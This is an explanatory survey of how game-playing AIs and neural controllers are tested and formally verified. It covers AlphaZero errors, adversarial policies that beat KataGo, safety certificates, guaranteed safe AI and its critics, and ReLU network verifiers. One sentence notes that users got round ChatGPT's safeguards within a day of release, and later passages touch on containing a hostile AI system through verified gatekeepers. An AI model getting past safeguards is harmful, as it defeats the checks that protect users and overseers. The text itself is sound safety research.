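Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style players from scratch on two games that have exact solvers, Connect Four (on the usual six-by-seven board) and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

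The Chomp solver gives each position a Grundy number, which is the smallest non-negative whole number that does not belong to any position one move away. For example, a single row of three squares has Grundy number 2, because its moves lead to a row of two squares, numbered 1, or a single square, numbered 0. A position numbered 0 is lost for the player to move, and the winning moves from any other position are those that lead to a position numbered 0. Bouton's binary sum identifies lost positions and winning moves in Nim in the same way.

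On square Chomp boards, the standard player looked perfect. In one sample game on each of the 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the first player made a winning move at every turn. Its first move removed everything except the top row and the left column, leaving two equal arms. The game is then equivalent to Nim with two equal piles, and the player won by evening up the arms after each of its opponent's moves.

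Rectangular boards have no such simple symmetry, and the standard player did much worse on them. Kong and colleagues trained a second version of each player with an extra term in the training objective, which pushed the network towards moves that the solver rated best. This version did not use the solver during play.

| Player | Moves matching the solver in full games | Games with no mismatch | Matches from random starts |
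|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four, solver-trained | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9×10, standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10, solver-trained | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11, standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11, solver-trained | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

Testing the two solver-trained Chomp players only in full games, or only on positions reached by random moves, would have missed one player's errors. The 10×11 player made no errors in full games but made six on the random positions. The 9×10 player made no errors on the random positions but made mistakes in 26 of the 60 full games.

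The 60 clean games on the 10×11 board do not prove that the player always wins when it moves first. A proof must cover every legal reply, but the player was playing against itself, so the games covered only the replies that its own policy chose. The six errors show that it does not play correctly from every position. It may still always win when it moves first, because the errors may have occurred in positions that it would never allow if it had made all the earlier moves itself.

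The Connect Four figures are harder to interpret because the solver's scores also reflect how quickly a player wins or loses. A winning move that takes longer than necessary counts as a mismatch, as does a move that loses sooner than necessary. In one sample game by the standard player, the first player opened away from the centre column, which turned a forced win into a forced loss. Its next move was also a mismatch, but it only made the loss come sooner. The 78.5 per cent figure therefore understates how often the player preserved the result of the game. In Chomp, every mismatch turns a winning position into a losing one.

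These players also had little training. Kong and colleagues used 14,000 games of self-play for each Connect Four player and 7,000 for each Chomp player. They did not report matches against humans or established programs, so their results cannot show that a superhuman player makes these errors. (The Leela results are better evidence for that.)

The experiment suggests why self-play can leave errors uncorrected. In the standard Connect Four player's games, 814 positions were losing for the player to move, according to the solver. In 117 of them, that player went on to win because the opponent failed to take advantage. AlphaZero-style training uses the result of each game to teach the network how good the positions in that game were, so games like these label losing positions as wins.

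### Correct moves with incorrect estimates

Tic-tac-toe has few enough legal positions that researchers can check a network's estimate of every one. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) had AlphaZero-style players play 1,000 games against a perfect opponent. The players soon reached the draws expected from optimal play. The researchers then compared the network's estimate of each position with its true value and found that many estimates were badly wrong.

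The squared difference between the network's estimate and the true value ranges from 0 to 4 when a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. This error was above 3 in about 4 per cent of positions, where the network confidently predicted a loss in a won position or a win in a lost one. The errors were largest in positions that came up rarely or never in training.

In some positions, the network gave a high probability to a winning move while estimating that the position was lost. AlphaZero's training objective rewards accurate move probabilities and accurate position estimates separately, but does not require the two to agree. Search can still find the right move, which hides the contradiction. The contradiction would matter to an operator who used the estimates to tell when the program was in trouble, even if every move so far had been correct.

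The claim of optimal play has weaker support than the finding about estimates. Grupen and colleagues checked the estimates in every legal position but judged the moves by the results of games, which reach only some positions.

To find bad estimates in Connect Four, researchers made a trained player choose the move it rated lowest at every turn, which led to positions that training had neglected. Over 100,000 games, they found 52,768 different endgame positions with a squared error above 1. The player had trained on 7.5 million games, more than 500 times as many as Kong and colleagues used, so a small training budget can't be the only reason for errors in this kind of system. A modified training method reduced the average error in those positions from 2.36 to 1.29, a large improvement, but the estimates were still far from accurate.

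### Opponents trained to find mistakes

Nobody has solved Go on the full 19×19 board, so there is no perfect player to compare a program with. Researchers can still test a program by training an opponent to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained one against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it had no direct access to the numbers inside the network. The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, though this worked only when KataGo used little or no search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. This prevented that failure by construction,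 much as removing illegal moves guarantees legal play.

A second attacker found a different weakness. KataGo could misjudge the safety of a large ring-shaped group of its own stones and let the attacker capture the whole group. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

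The attacker that beat KataGo lost to amateurs, so it did not win by being better at Go overall. Human experts could also learn its strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo's record against strong players had not revealed this weakness.

A trained attacker gives a lower bound on a policy's exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against the policy than against perfect play. If the attacker wins often, the policy must be highly exploitable, but a failed attack does not establish that the policy is safe, because a better attacker might still win.

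This difference proved important when Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on examples of the weakness.** KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions that showed the problem. KataGo then defended well against the original attacker, but a newly trained one won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even with 65,536 simulations per move. Another attacker exploited an unrelated blunder and won 91 per cent against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations.
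- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the attackers it had trained against. The next attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations.
- **A different kind of network.** Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small local patches. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer instead, in case the local patches were to blame. An attacker won 78 per cent of games against it at 65,536 simulations.

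The defences did make attacks harder. Against the program from the nine rounds, one attacker trained from an earlier starting point won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any single attacker that did not adapt took little computing power. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, although finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences.

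Their experiments cover KataGo versions up to May 2024, so they do not settle how a later version would fare.

### Does imperfect play matter for safety?

One reply is that safety seldom requires perfection. A car that brakes earlier than necessary loses a little time but doesn't hit anything. Similarly, Zhou and Riis's seven-pile Nim policy never made an illegal move, even when it played badly.

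The reply is logically correct. If every optimal move is safe and so are many others, a policy can often miss the optimal move without ever making an unsafe one. A match rate of 78.5 per cent in Connect Four is therefore weak evidence about safety until someone specifies which mismatches are harmful.

But a more lenient specification still has to hold in every position it covers, and the evidence does not show that the remaining errors are harmless. Suppose a chess program is only required never to turn a won or drawn position into a lost one. In endgames with a queen on each side, Leela made 36 mistakes with 400 simulations per move. The error rates that Haque and colleagues report imply that 30 of these were in winning positions and six in drawn ones. A mistake in a winning position is acceptable under this specification if the game is still a draw, but all six mistakes in drawn positions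 violate it. With 1,600 simulations, the mistakes in winning positions disappeared, but the error rate in drawn positions did not change.

KataGo also failed to meet a standard well short of perfection. Under one of Tseng and colleagues' definitions, a program is robust if an opponent cannot induce it to make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, and none of their defended programs met that definition.

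A better objection is that a policy in ordinary use may not face an opponent trained to defeat it. An aircraft's landing system, for example, must handle bad weather, but the weather doesn't adapt to exploit the system's weaknesses. This is a good reason not to treat the attackers' win rates as estimates of how often a policy would fail in normal operation. Herbert Simon made a similar defence of the program that Parnas broke, but it would be a strange defence of a Go program, since every opponent is trying to beat it.

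A learned policy can still make mistakes when no one is attacking it. Haque and colleagues found Leela's mistakes by checking positions one by one, without an opponent. When there is no attacker, the harm depends on how often the policy encounters states in which it fails, and a record of wins in other states does not measure that. A developer who accepts an imperfect policy therefore has to say which errors are tolerable, and then show either that the policy makes no others or that the others are rare enough in the conditions where people will use it.

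## What must a safety certificate for a policy state?

A safety certificate is evidence that a policy has a stated property under stated assumptions, and someone other than its maker must be able to check it. "The car drives safely" is too vague to be such a property. The certificate must specify the exact policy, the states it may start from, the states that count as harm, how other traffic may behave, and how long the claim holds. It must also specify whether the claim holds in every case or only with a given probability.

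*Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes this kind of claim as

$$E, M \models P$$

which means that the system $M$ satisfies the property $P$ in the environment $E$. For a policy, leaving out $E$ is rarely an option. Each action changes the next state the policy sees, so the proof has to cover the closed loop, which is the policy and its surroundings taken together.

### A car that keeps its distance

Suppose a neural network controls the accelerator and brakes of a car that follows another car in a single lane. With numbers chosen for illustration, a complete claim might look like this:

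| Part | Car-following task |
|---|---|
| Policy as deployed | The trained network, including its rounding and the code around it. Ten times a second it reads the gap and both speeds, and sets an acceleration between −6 and +2 m/s². |
| Starting states | The gap is at least 50 m, neither car exceeds 30 m/s, and the following car is no faster than the one in front. |
| Bad states | The gap is zero or less. |
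| Model of the surroundings | The car in front never reverses and never brakes harder than 8 m/s². The following car carries out every command exactly. The measured gap is within 1 m of the true one. Nobody cuts in. |
| Time span | The whole trip, however long it lasts. |
| Strength | Every behaviour that the model allows. |

The property itself is short. In signal temporal logic, one of the notations that Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, it is

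$$\Box_{[0,\infty)}\,(d > 0)$$

where $d$ is the gap and the box means "at every moment in this interval". Replacing ∞ with 60 gives a claim about the first minute, which is usually easier to prove but much weaker. A car that is 1 m behind the other after sixty seconds, and closing at 10 m/s, has not violated it.

The last row of the table also affects what the model must include. A claim about every case needs only a list of what the car in front may do. A claim that the chance of a collision is at most one in a million per hour also requires knowing how often drivers brake hard. Over a million independent hours, that bound allows a 63 per cent chance of at least one collision.

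### Safe states, avoidable failures and faults

The starting states exclude situations in which a crash is already inevitable, since no policy could pass a test that included them. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) gives definitions that separate bad luck from bad decisions. These definitions allow an action to have several possible outcomes and always use the worst one.

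- A policy is safe in a state if none of its possible runs from there reaches a bad state.
- A state is safe if at least one policy is safe in it.
- A failure is avoidable if it starts from a safe state. (Jain and colleagues call such a state a bug.)
- A fault is a single decision, taken in a safe state, that can lead to an unsafe one.

In symbols, each state has a value under the policy $\pi$, which is 1 if the policy can end up in a bad state and 0 if it cannot:

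$$V^\pi(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is bad}\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a goal}\\ \max_{s'} V^\pi(s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ ranges over the states the policy's action could lead to. The best achievable value, $V^*(s)$, is the minimum of $V^\pi(s)$ over all policies. A state is safe if $V^*(s) = 0$, and a failure from $s$ is avoidable if $V^*(s) = 0$ but $V^\pi(s) = 1$.

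One of Jain and colleagues' test problems is a truck on a line of numbered positions that must not drive past the end. In a simplified version, the policy changes the speed by at most one unit per step, and the truck then moves that many positions. A truck at speed 4 that brakes at every step travels another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 positions, so it is safe if it has at least 6 left. The following run ends badly:

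| Step | Positions left | Speed | Positions needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 3 | 3 | accelerate |
| 1 | 14 | 4 | 6 | accelerate |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 10 | brake |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | brake |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | brake |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | brake |
| 6 | past the end | 1 | | |

The fault is the decision at step 1. By step 2 the truck needs ten positions to stop and has nine, so no later decision can prevent the failure, although the truck doesn't pass the end until four steps later. An investigator who looked only at the last four decisions would find a policy braking as hard as it could. The failure was also avoidable at step 0, but the decision there was harmless.

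Jain and colleagues also test versions in which braking can fail. If braking can fail any number of times in a row, no moving truck in the simplified version is safe, because in the worst case it fails every time. A useful certificate would have to assume a limit on the number of failures or make a claim about probability instead.

### Why safety can be easier to decide than best play

Finding one way to avoid failure from a state is enough to show that the state is safe. At step 1, the truck has 14 positions left and needs 6, so the state is safe, and we can establish this without comparing routes or delivery times. Jain and colleagues note that deciding safety is hard in general, but almost all the states in their test problems took only a fraction of a second to decide. Their fastest method often succeeded by finding a loop of harmless states that the policy could repeat forever.

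The advantage depends on having many harmless options. "Never get checkmated" is also a safety property, but deciding whether White can meet it from the opening position of chess is about as hard as solving the game, because it means finding out whether White can force at least a draw.

A safety property only rules out bad states, so a loop that avoids them counts as safe. Likewise, a car that stops permanently on a motorway satisfies the car-following property. For states in a loop, the equation for $V^\pi$ has more than one solution, since every state could take its value from the next one. Jain and colleagues use the smallest solution, which gives a harmless loop the value 0.

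If progress matters, the specification has to require it separately from safety. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must visit two rooms repeatedly, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and reach the break room at least once. Only the conference room rule is a safety property. Adding the other two requirements brings back some of the difficulty of playing optimally, because the robot can no longer meet the specification by standing still.

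### Gaps in the specification and the model

A chess program can model chess exactly because the rules fully define the game. A programmer can code them wrongly or use a different rule for repetition, but there is nothing more to learn about how a bishop moves. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a similar advantage in the classic successes of formal verification, such as device drivers, where the boundary between the system and its environment is well defined. But in city traffic, it may be impossible even to list all the variables that matter.

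The usual remedy is an over-approximation. The car-following model allows the driver in front to brake at up to 8 m/s² at any moment, rather than predicting when they will brake. This includes everything a real driver is likely to do. But a model can allow too much. If this one let another car cut in at any distance and any speed, no moving state would be safe and no policy could be certified.

Requirements can also be missing. The example has no car behind, so a policy that brakes hard for no reason could satisfy the property and still cause rear-end collisions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) warns that a measure which tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises against it. Training a policy only to keep the front gap open pushes it towards this kind of loophole.

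If the model is wrong, the car may crash even though the proof is correct about the model. On a wet road, the car might decelerate at only 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 6 m/s². At 30 m/s, this would double its stopping distance from 75 m to 150 m. Models can also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that once human drivers are used to automated cars, they may behave more aggressively around them.

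They give a simple way to account for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

The car-following policy takes 36,000 steps an hour. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the formula guarantees only about a 96.5 per cent chance of staying safe for that hour. The true chance may be much higher, since most modelling errors do not cause a crash, but the proof alone cannot show that. To guarantee a failure rate of one in a million per hour, $\epsilon$ would have to be about 3 in 100 billion, which is far too small to confirm by ordinary observation.

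### When the input is a camera image

The car-following policy receives three numbers, but many driving systems start from images. For these systems, one would like to prove that the system detects and avoids every pedestrian in any image, in any weather and from any camera angle (*CAMUS*, 2019). Nobody has an exact definition of which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. Defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head does not help, because those parts have no pixel definitions either (*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, 2018).

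*VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing such systems, instead places the specification on the whole closed loop. "The car never touches a person" concerns positions in the world, so it doesn't need a definition in pixels, but a proof of it still needs an account of how scenes turn into images and how the network processes them. *CAMUS* proposes using a simulator, where the programmer sets the number and position of the pedestrians and therefore knows the right answer for every image. A proof would then cover whatever the simulator can produce. *CAMUS* cites a fatal accident in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck against a bright sky. The simulator would have to reproduce that kind of glare for the proof to cover such cases.

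If a camera measured the gap in the car-following task, the proof about the controller could stay the same. But most of the risk would then come from the assumption that the measured gap is within 1 m of the true one, which would need support from tests.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide certificates for AI systems far more capable than a car-following controller. Their framework, guaranteed safe AI, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier may prove that the system always meets the specification in the model, or prove an upper limit on the probability of harm. They also accept a weaker result, an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as computing time increases.

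Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot give enough confidence because testers may miss what an adversary later finds. Evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also cite civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for quantitative models but a weaker one for formal proofs, since most bridges are built without them.

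To the objection that the world is too complex to model, they give three replies:

- The model can include its own uncertainty. For people, it can list a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to cover all of them.
- An AI system that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

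The reply about dangerous plans is the weakest. A plan needs to work along only one path, while a safety proof has to cover every path the model allows. A system might also predict the world well without giving anyone a model they could inspect. The point about assumptions is right, but writing an assumption down does not make it more likely to be true.

### Objections that also apply to narrow controllers

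*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) as the two most substantive critiques. It quotes Dickson's objections and answers them in turn.

Dickson's central objection is that a proof is about a model, not the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Formal tools helped rule out certain bugs in its onboard software, but nobody had a proof that the landing would succeed. *In response to critiques* replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature.

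This objection applies to every physical controller, including the one in the car. The reply shows how to manage the gap, since engineers can measure how hard cars brake and leave a margin. It doesn't close the gap, because the limit of 8 m/s² is measured, not proved. Dickson's related objection, that a proof would need complete data about initial conditions, is much less of a problem here because the car's certificate covers a range of starting states, so nobody has to know the exact one.

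Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a given machine is the one described in the proof. *In response to critiques* suggests cryptographic authentication backed by tamper-resistant hardware. For the car, this could confirm that the installed network is the certified one, but ordinary inspection would still be needed to check that the brake pads are in the condition the model assumes.

He also expects guarantees to hold only for short periods. The proposed answer is to certify a system for a limited time and move it to a safe mode when that time runs out, unless a new proof is ready. This suits a machine with a safe mode, such as a car that can pull over, better than a general agent, because stopping the agent does not undo messages it has already sent or code it has installed elsewhere.

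### Objections that apply mainly to general agents

Hatfield-Dodds argues that the numbers inside a modern model are impossible to reason about, since even a small model has a few billion of them. This is a serious obstacle to proofs about large language models, but not necessarily to proofs about narrow controllers. The networks that Jain and colleagues trained for their test problems had hidden layers of 16 to 256 units. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose avoiding the problem by checking the system's output and ignoring how the system produced it. If an AI system writes a program and a proof, the checker needs to examine only the program and the proof.

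Checking the output works only if someone can specify what makes an output harmful. A commenter on Dickson's essay illustrates why this can be hard. We can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, because that claim is about the program's own behaviour. A proof that it will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet would have to account for every way in which other systems could be harmed. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Dickson that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. That answers the objection for infrastructure, which he said was his focus, but not for an agent that acts among systems nobody designed to be verifiable.

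Much of the disagreement about DNA synthesis machines comes from the same difference. Hatfield-Dodds objects to a proposal that the machines prove their products safe for humans, which he thinks would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a narrower guarantee. *In response to critiques* goes further and suggests proving that a virus cannot infect people, by modelling how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. Because this is an over-approximation, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It would be sound only if the model covered every route to infection. *In response to critiques* acknowledges that the wider scheme is beyond current capabilities.

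The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. *In response to critiques* recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, but does not consider it promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether AI will soon help people write good models and specifications. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but expects help with modelling to come too late. The reply cites a year in which success on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26 to 63 per cent, but this is evidence that AI will help with proofs, which Dickson already accepts.

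### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of these ideas in the literature above is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple originally directed. Its aims in early 2024 were to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

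Both aims have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so he no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialised ones. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, his successor, Ammann, describes moving the £18 million set aside for that work towards tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

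The programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity, where the evidence is strongest. In an earlier programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. However, a verified firewall does not certify the decisions of the AI system behind it. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* welcomed the prospect of better software security but called it "not really an AI safety agenda", which is too dismissive if secure software limits what a hostile AI system can break into.

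Ammann still plans to extend the tools to physical systems with neural controllers, such as power grids, before the programme ends in late 2027. As AI systems find more of the proofs, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. She also lists showing that a proof applies to the system actually in use as an open problem.

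## Can a neural network's single decisions be proved safe?

A certificate for the car-following policy has to cover a whole trip. It is easier to prove a claim about a single decision, such as "whenever the gap is under 20 m and the car is closing at more than 10 m/s, the network brakes". The proof requires no model of the other driver, because the claim is only about what the network outputs for given inputs. However, the claim still covers far too many inputs to check one by one.

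### The one-step question

Most research on such proofs concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies the function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The last layer typically gives one score per action, and the policy picks the action with the highest score.

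Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define the one-step problem with a network $f$, a region of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of forbidden outputs $\mathcal{Y}$. The policy violates the property exactly when

$$\exists x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

In their example, a robot can go forward, left or right. The region contains the sensor reading for an obstacle directly ahead, plus every reading that differs from it by at most a fixed amount of noise. The robot must not choose "forward" for any reading in that region.

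A much smaller network is enough to show how a proof works. Suppose it has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and must choose between a safe action and a forbidden one. The safe action's score exceeds the forbidden action's score by

$$1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

This number is the safe action's lead. The policy is safe on the whole region if the lead is always above 0. (A tie counts as a failure.)

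### Bounds and splitting

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, pushes a range of values through the network one step at a time. Here $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1, as does the second. If both were 1, the lead would be 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so the method reports a range from −0.5 to 1.5.

The over-approximation of the outputs proves safety only if it does not overlap the forbidden set. If it lies entirely inside that set, the policy certainly fails, which is the test for a violation that Marzari and colleagues give for methods of this kind. The range from −0.5 to 1.5 only partly overlaps the forbidden values, so the answer is "don't know".

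The bounds are loose because the method treats the two ReLUs separately. They could both equal 1 only if each input exceeded the other by 1, which is impossible. Splitting the problem according to which input is larger removes the impossible combination:

| Case | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| $x_1 \ge x_2$ | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
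| $x_2 \ge x_1$ | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Every input falls into at least one of the two cases, and the lead is at least 0.5 in both, so the policy is safe on the whole region.

Branch and bound automates this. The verifier computes bounds for the whole region and, if they don't settle whether it is safe, splits the region and computes bounds for each part. It stops when it has proved every part safe or found an input that fails. It can also split the input ranges. Halving the ranges of both $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives four small squares, and interval bounds then prove a lead of at least 0.5 in each. Halving only one range gives a lower bound of 0, which is not enough to prove a lead.

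In principle, the splitting can always finish for a ReLU network, because each ReLU is either on (passing its input through) or off (giving 0), which leaves finitely many on-off patterns. Once a pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can find its worst value on a region with flat sides. A verifier that tries every pattern is therefore complete.

### Better bounds

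Better bounds reduce the splitting. Linear bound propagation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two constants. For $z$ between −1 and 1, ReLU($z$) never exceeds $(z+1)/2$. Applying this to both ReLUs in the example gives a total of at most

$$\frac{(x_1 - x_2) + 1}{2} + \frac{(x_2 - x_1) + 1}{2} = 1$$

The inputs cancel out, so the lead is at least 0.5 and this tiny network needs no splitting. Larger networks usually need it because the straight lines introduce errors that can build up from layer to layer. Here, both ReLUs are 0 when $x_1 = x_2$, but the lines allow each to be as high as 0.5.

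For the lower line, any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 works, because ReLU($z$) is never less than $\alpha z$, so a verifier can search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds. α,β-CROWN, a leading tool, does this by gradient ascent, which improves the slopes in repeated small steps, according to its developers' description in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A poor choice of slope, or of which ReLU to split next, makes the bounds looser but never false. These choices are heuristics inside a sound procedure, like move ordering in alpha-beta search.

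### Searching for a counterexample

Constraint solving instead searches for an input that breaks the property. Guy Katz and colleagues introduced an influential solver of this kind in *Reluplex* (2017). It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes the main idea as letting a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairing the inconsistencies during the search.

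In the example, write $a$ and $b$ for the outputs of the two ReLUs. A counterexample needs $a + b \ge 1.5$. A simplified search might go like this:

1. The solver tries $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$. The sum is large enough, but both ReLUs should output 0.
2. It changes $x_1$ to 1, which makes $a = 1$ correct. But $b$ should now be 0.
3. Setting $b$ to 0 brings the sum down to 1, which is too small.
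4. The solver splits on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. If the difference is positive or zero, then $b = 0$ and $a = x_1 - x_2$, so $x_1 - x_2$ would have to be at least 1.5. It cannot exceed 1. The other case fails in the same way.

No counterexample exists, so the policy is safe. Reluplex splits on a ReLU only when repairs fail to fix it, and often it never has to split on most of them.

### Why the problem can take exponential time

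Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Verifiers avoid checking most of these, because many ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout the region and don't have to be split, and one split may fix several others. In the example, splitting on which input is larger fixed both ReLUs at once, leaving two cases instead of four.

There is no guarantee of such luck, because the one-step problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks. One way to see this is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, each clause is a condition such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Using 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can detect whether this clause fails:

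$$\mathrm{ReLU}(C - A - B)$$

The neuron outputs 1 if C is true and A and B are both false, and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per clause, the sum of their outputs is 0 exactly when every clause holds. The inputs must also be 0 or 1. For each input $x$, the expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is 0 at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and positive between them, so requiring it to be 0 rules out fractions. Deciding whether the network can output these values is then the same as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

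Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that Edoardo Manino built on the same principle from 100 random puzzles with known answers and up to 100 variables. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could quickly solve every such puzzle, and therefore every problem in the large class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such verifier exists.

However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A particular trained policy may still be easy to verify, and a sound verifier may prove many properties quickly and return "don't know" for the rest. The question is also decidable, since trying every on-off pattern would eventually give the answer.

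Even when two networks compute the same function, one can also be harder to verify than the other. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its ReLUs can switch on and off within the input region, which makes the property harder to prove. A timeout may therefore result from how the network was written, so it is little evidence of how safely the network behaves.

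### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system for keeping unmanned aircraft from colliding. Researchers trained 45 small networks for a prototype to replace a large lookup table. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, including the distance between them and their speeds. It gives a score to each of five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

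Katz and colleagues used these networks as the case study for *Reluplex*, which could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. One of the ten properties to be checked requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft. The usual benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. In the original experiments, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

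By 2026, three tools could decide all 186 properties within 116 seconds each. According to Ladner and colleagues, 139 of the properties hold and 47 do not. A deliberately basic tool that computed linear bounds without splitting the region proved only 54 of the 139, so most of the proofs needed more than bounds alone.

A proof here covers every input in the region, which no number of test flights could do. But each property covers only one advisory, and whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a sequence of them, so proving that they do requires a proof about the closed loop. A refuted property also does not mean that a collision would follow, since a later advisory might correct the mistake.

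### What current verifiers can handle

The clearest picture of progress comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The organisers concluded in both years that the best tools combine bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

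The overall percentage depends heavily on which questions the organisers include. These are the best results on five of the 2026 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 348 s | 62 of 62 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
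| CORA image classifiers | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |

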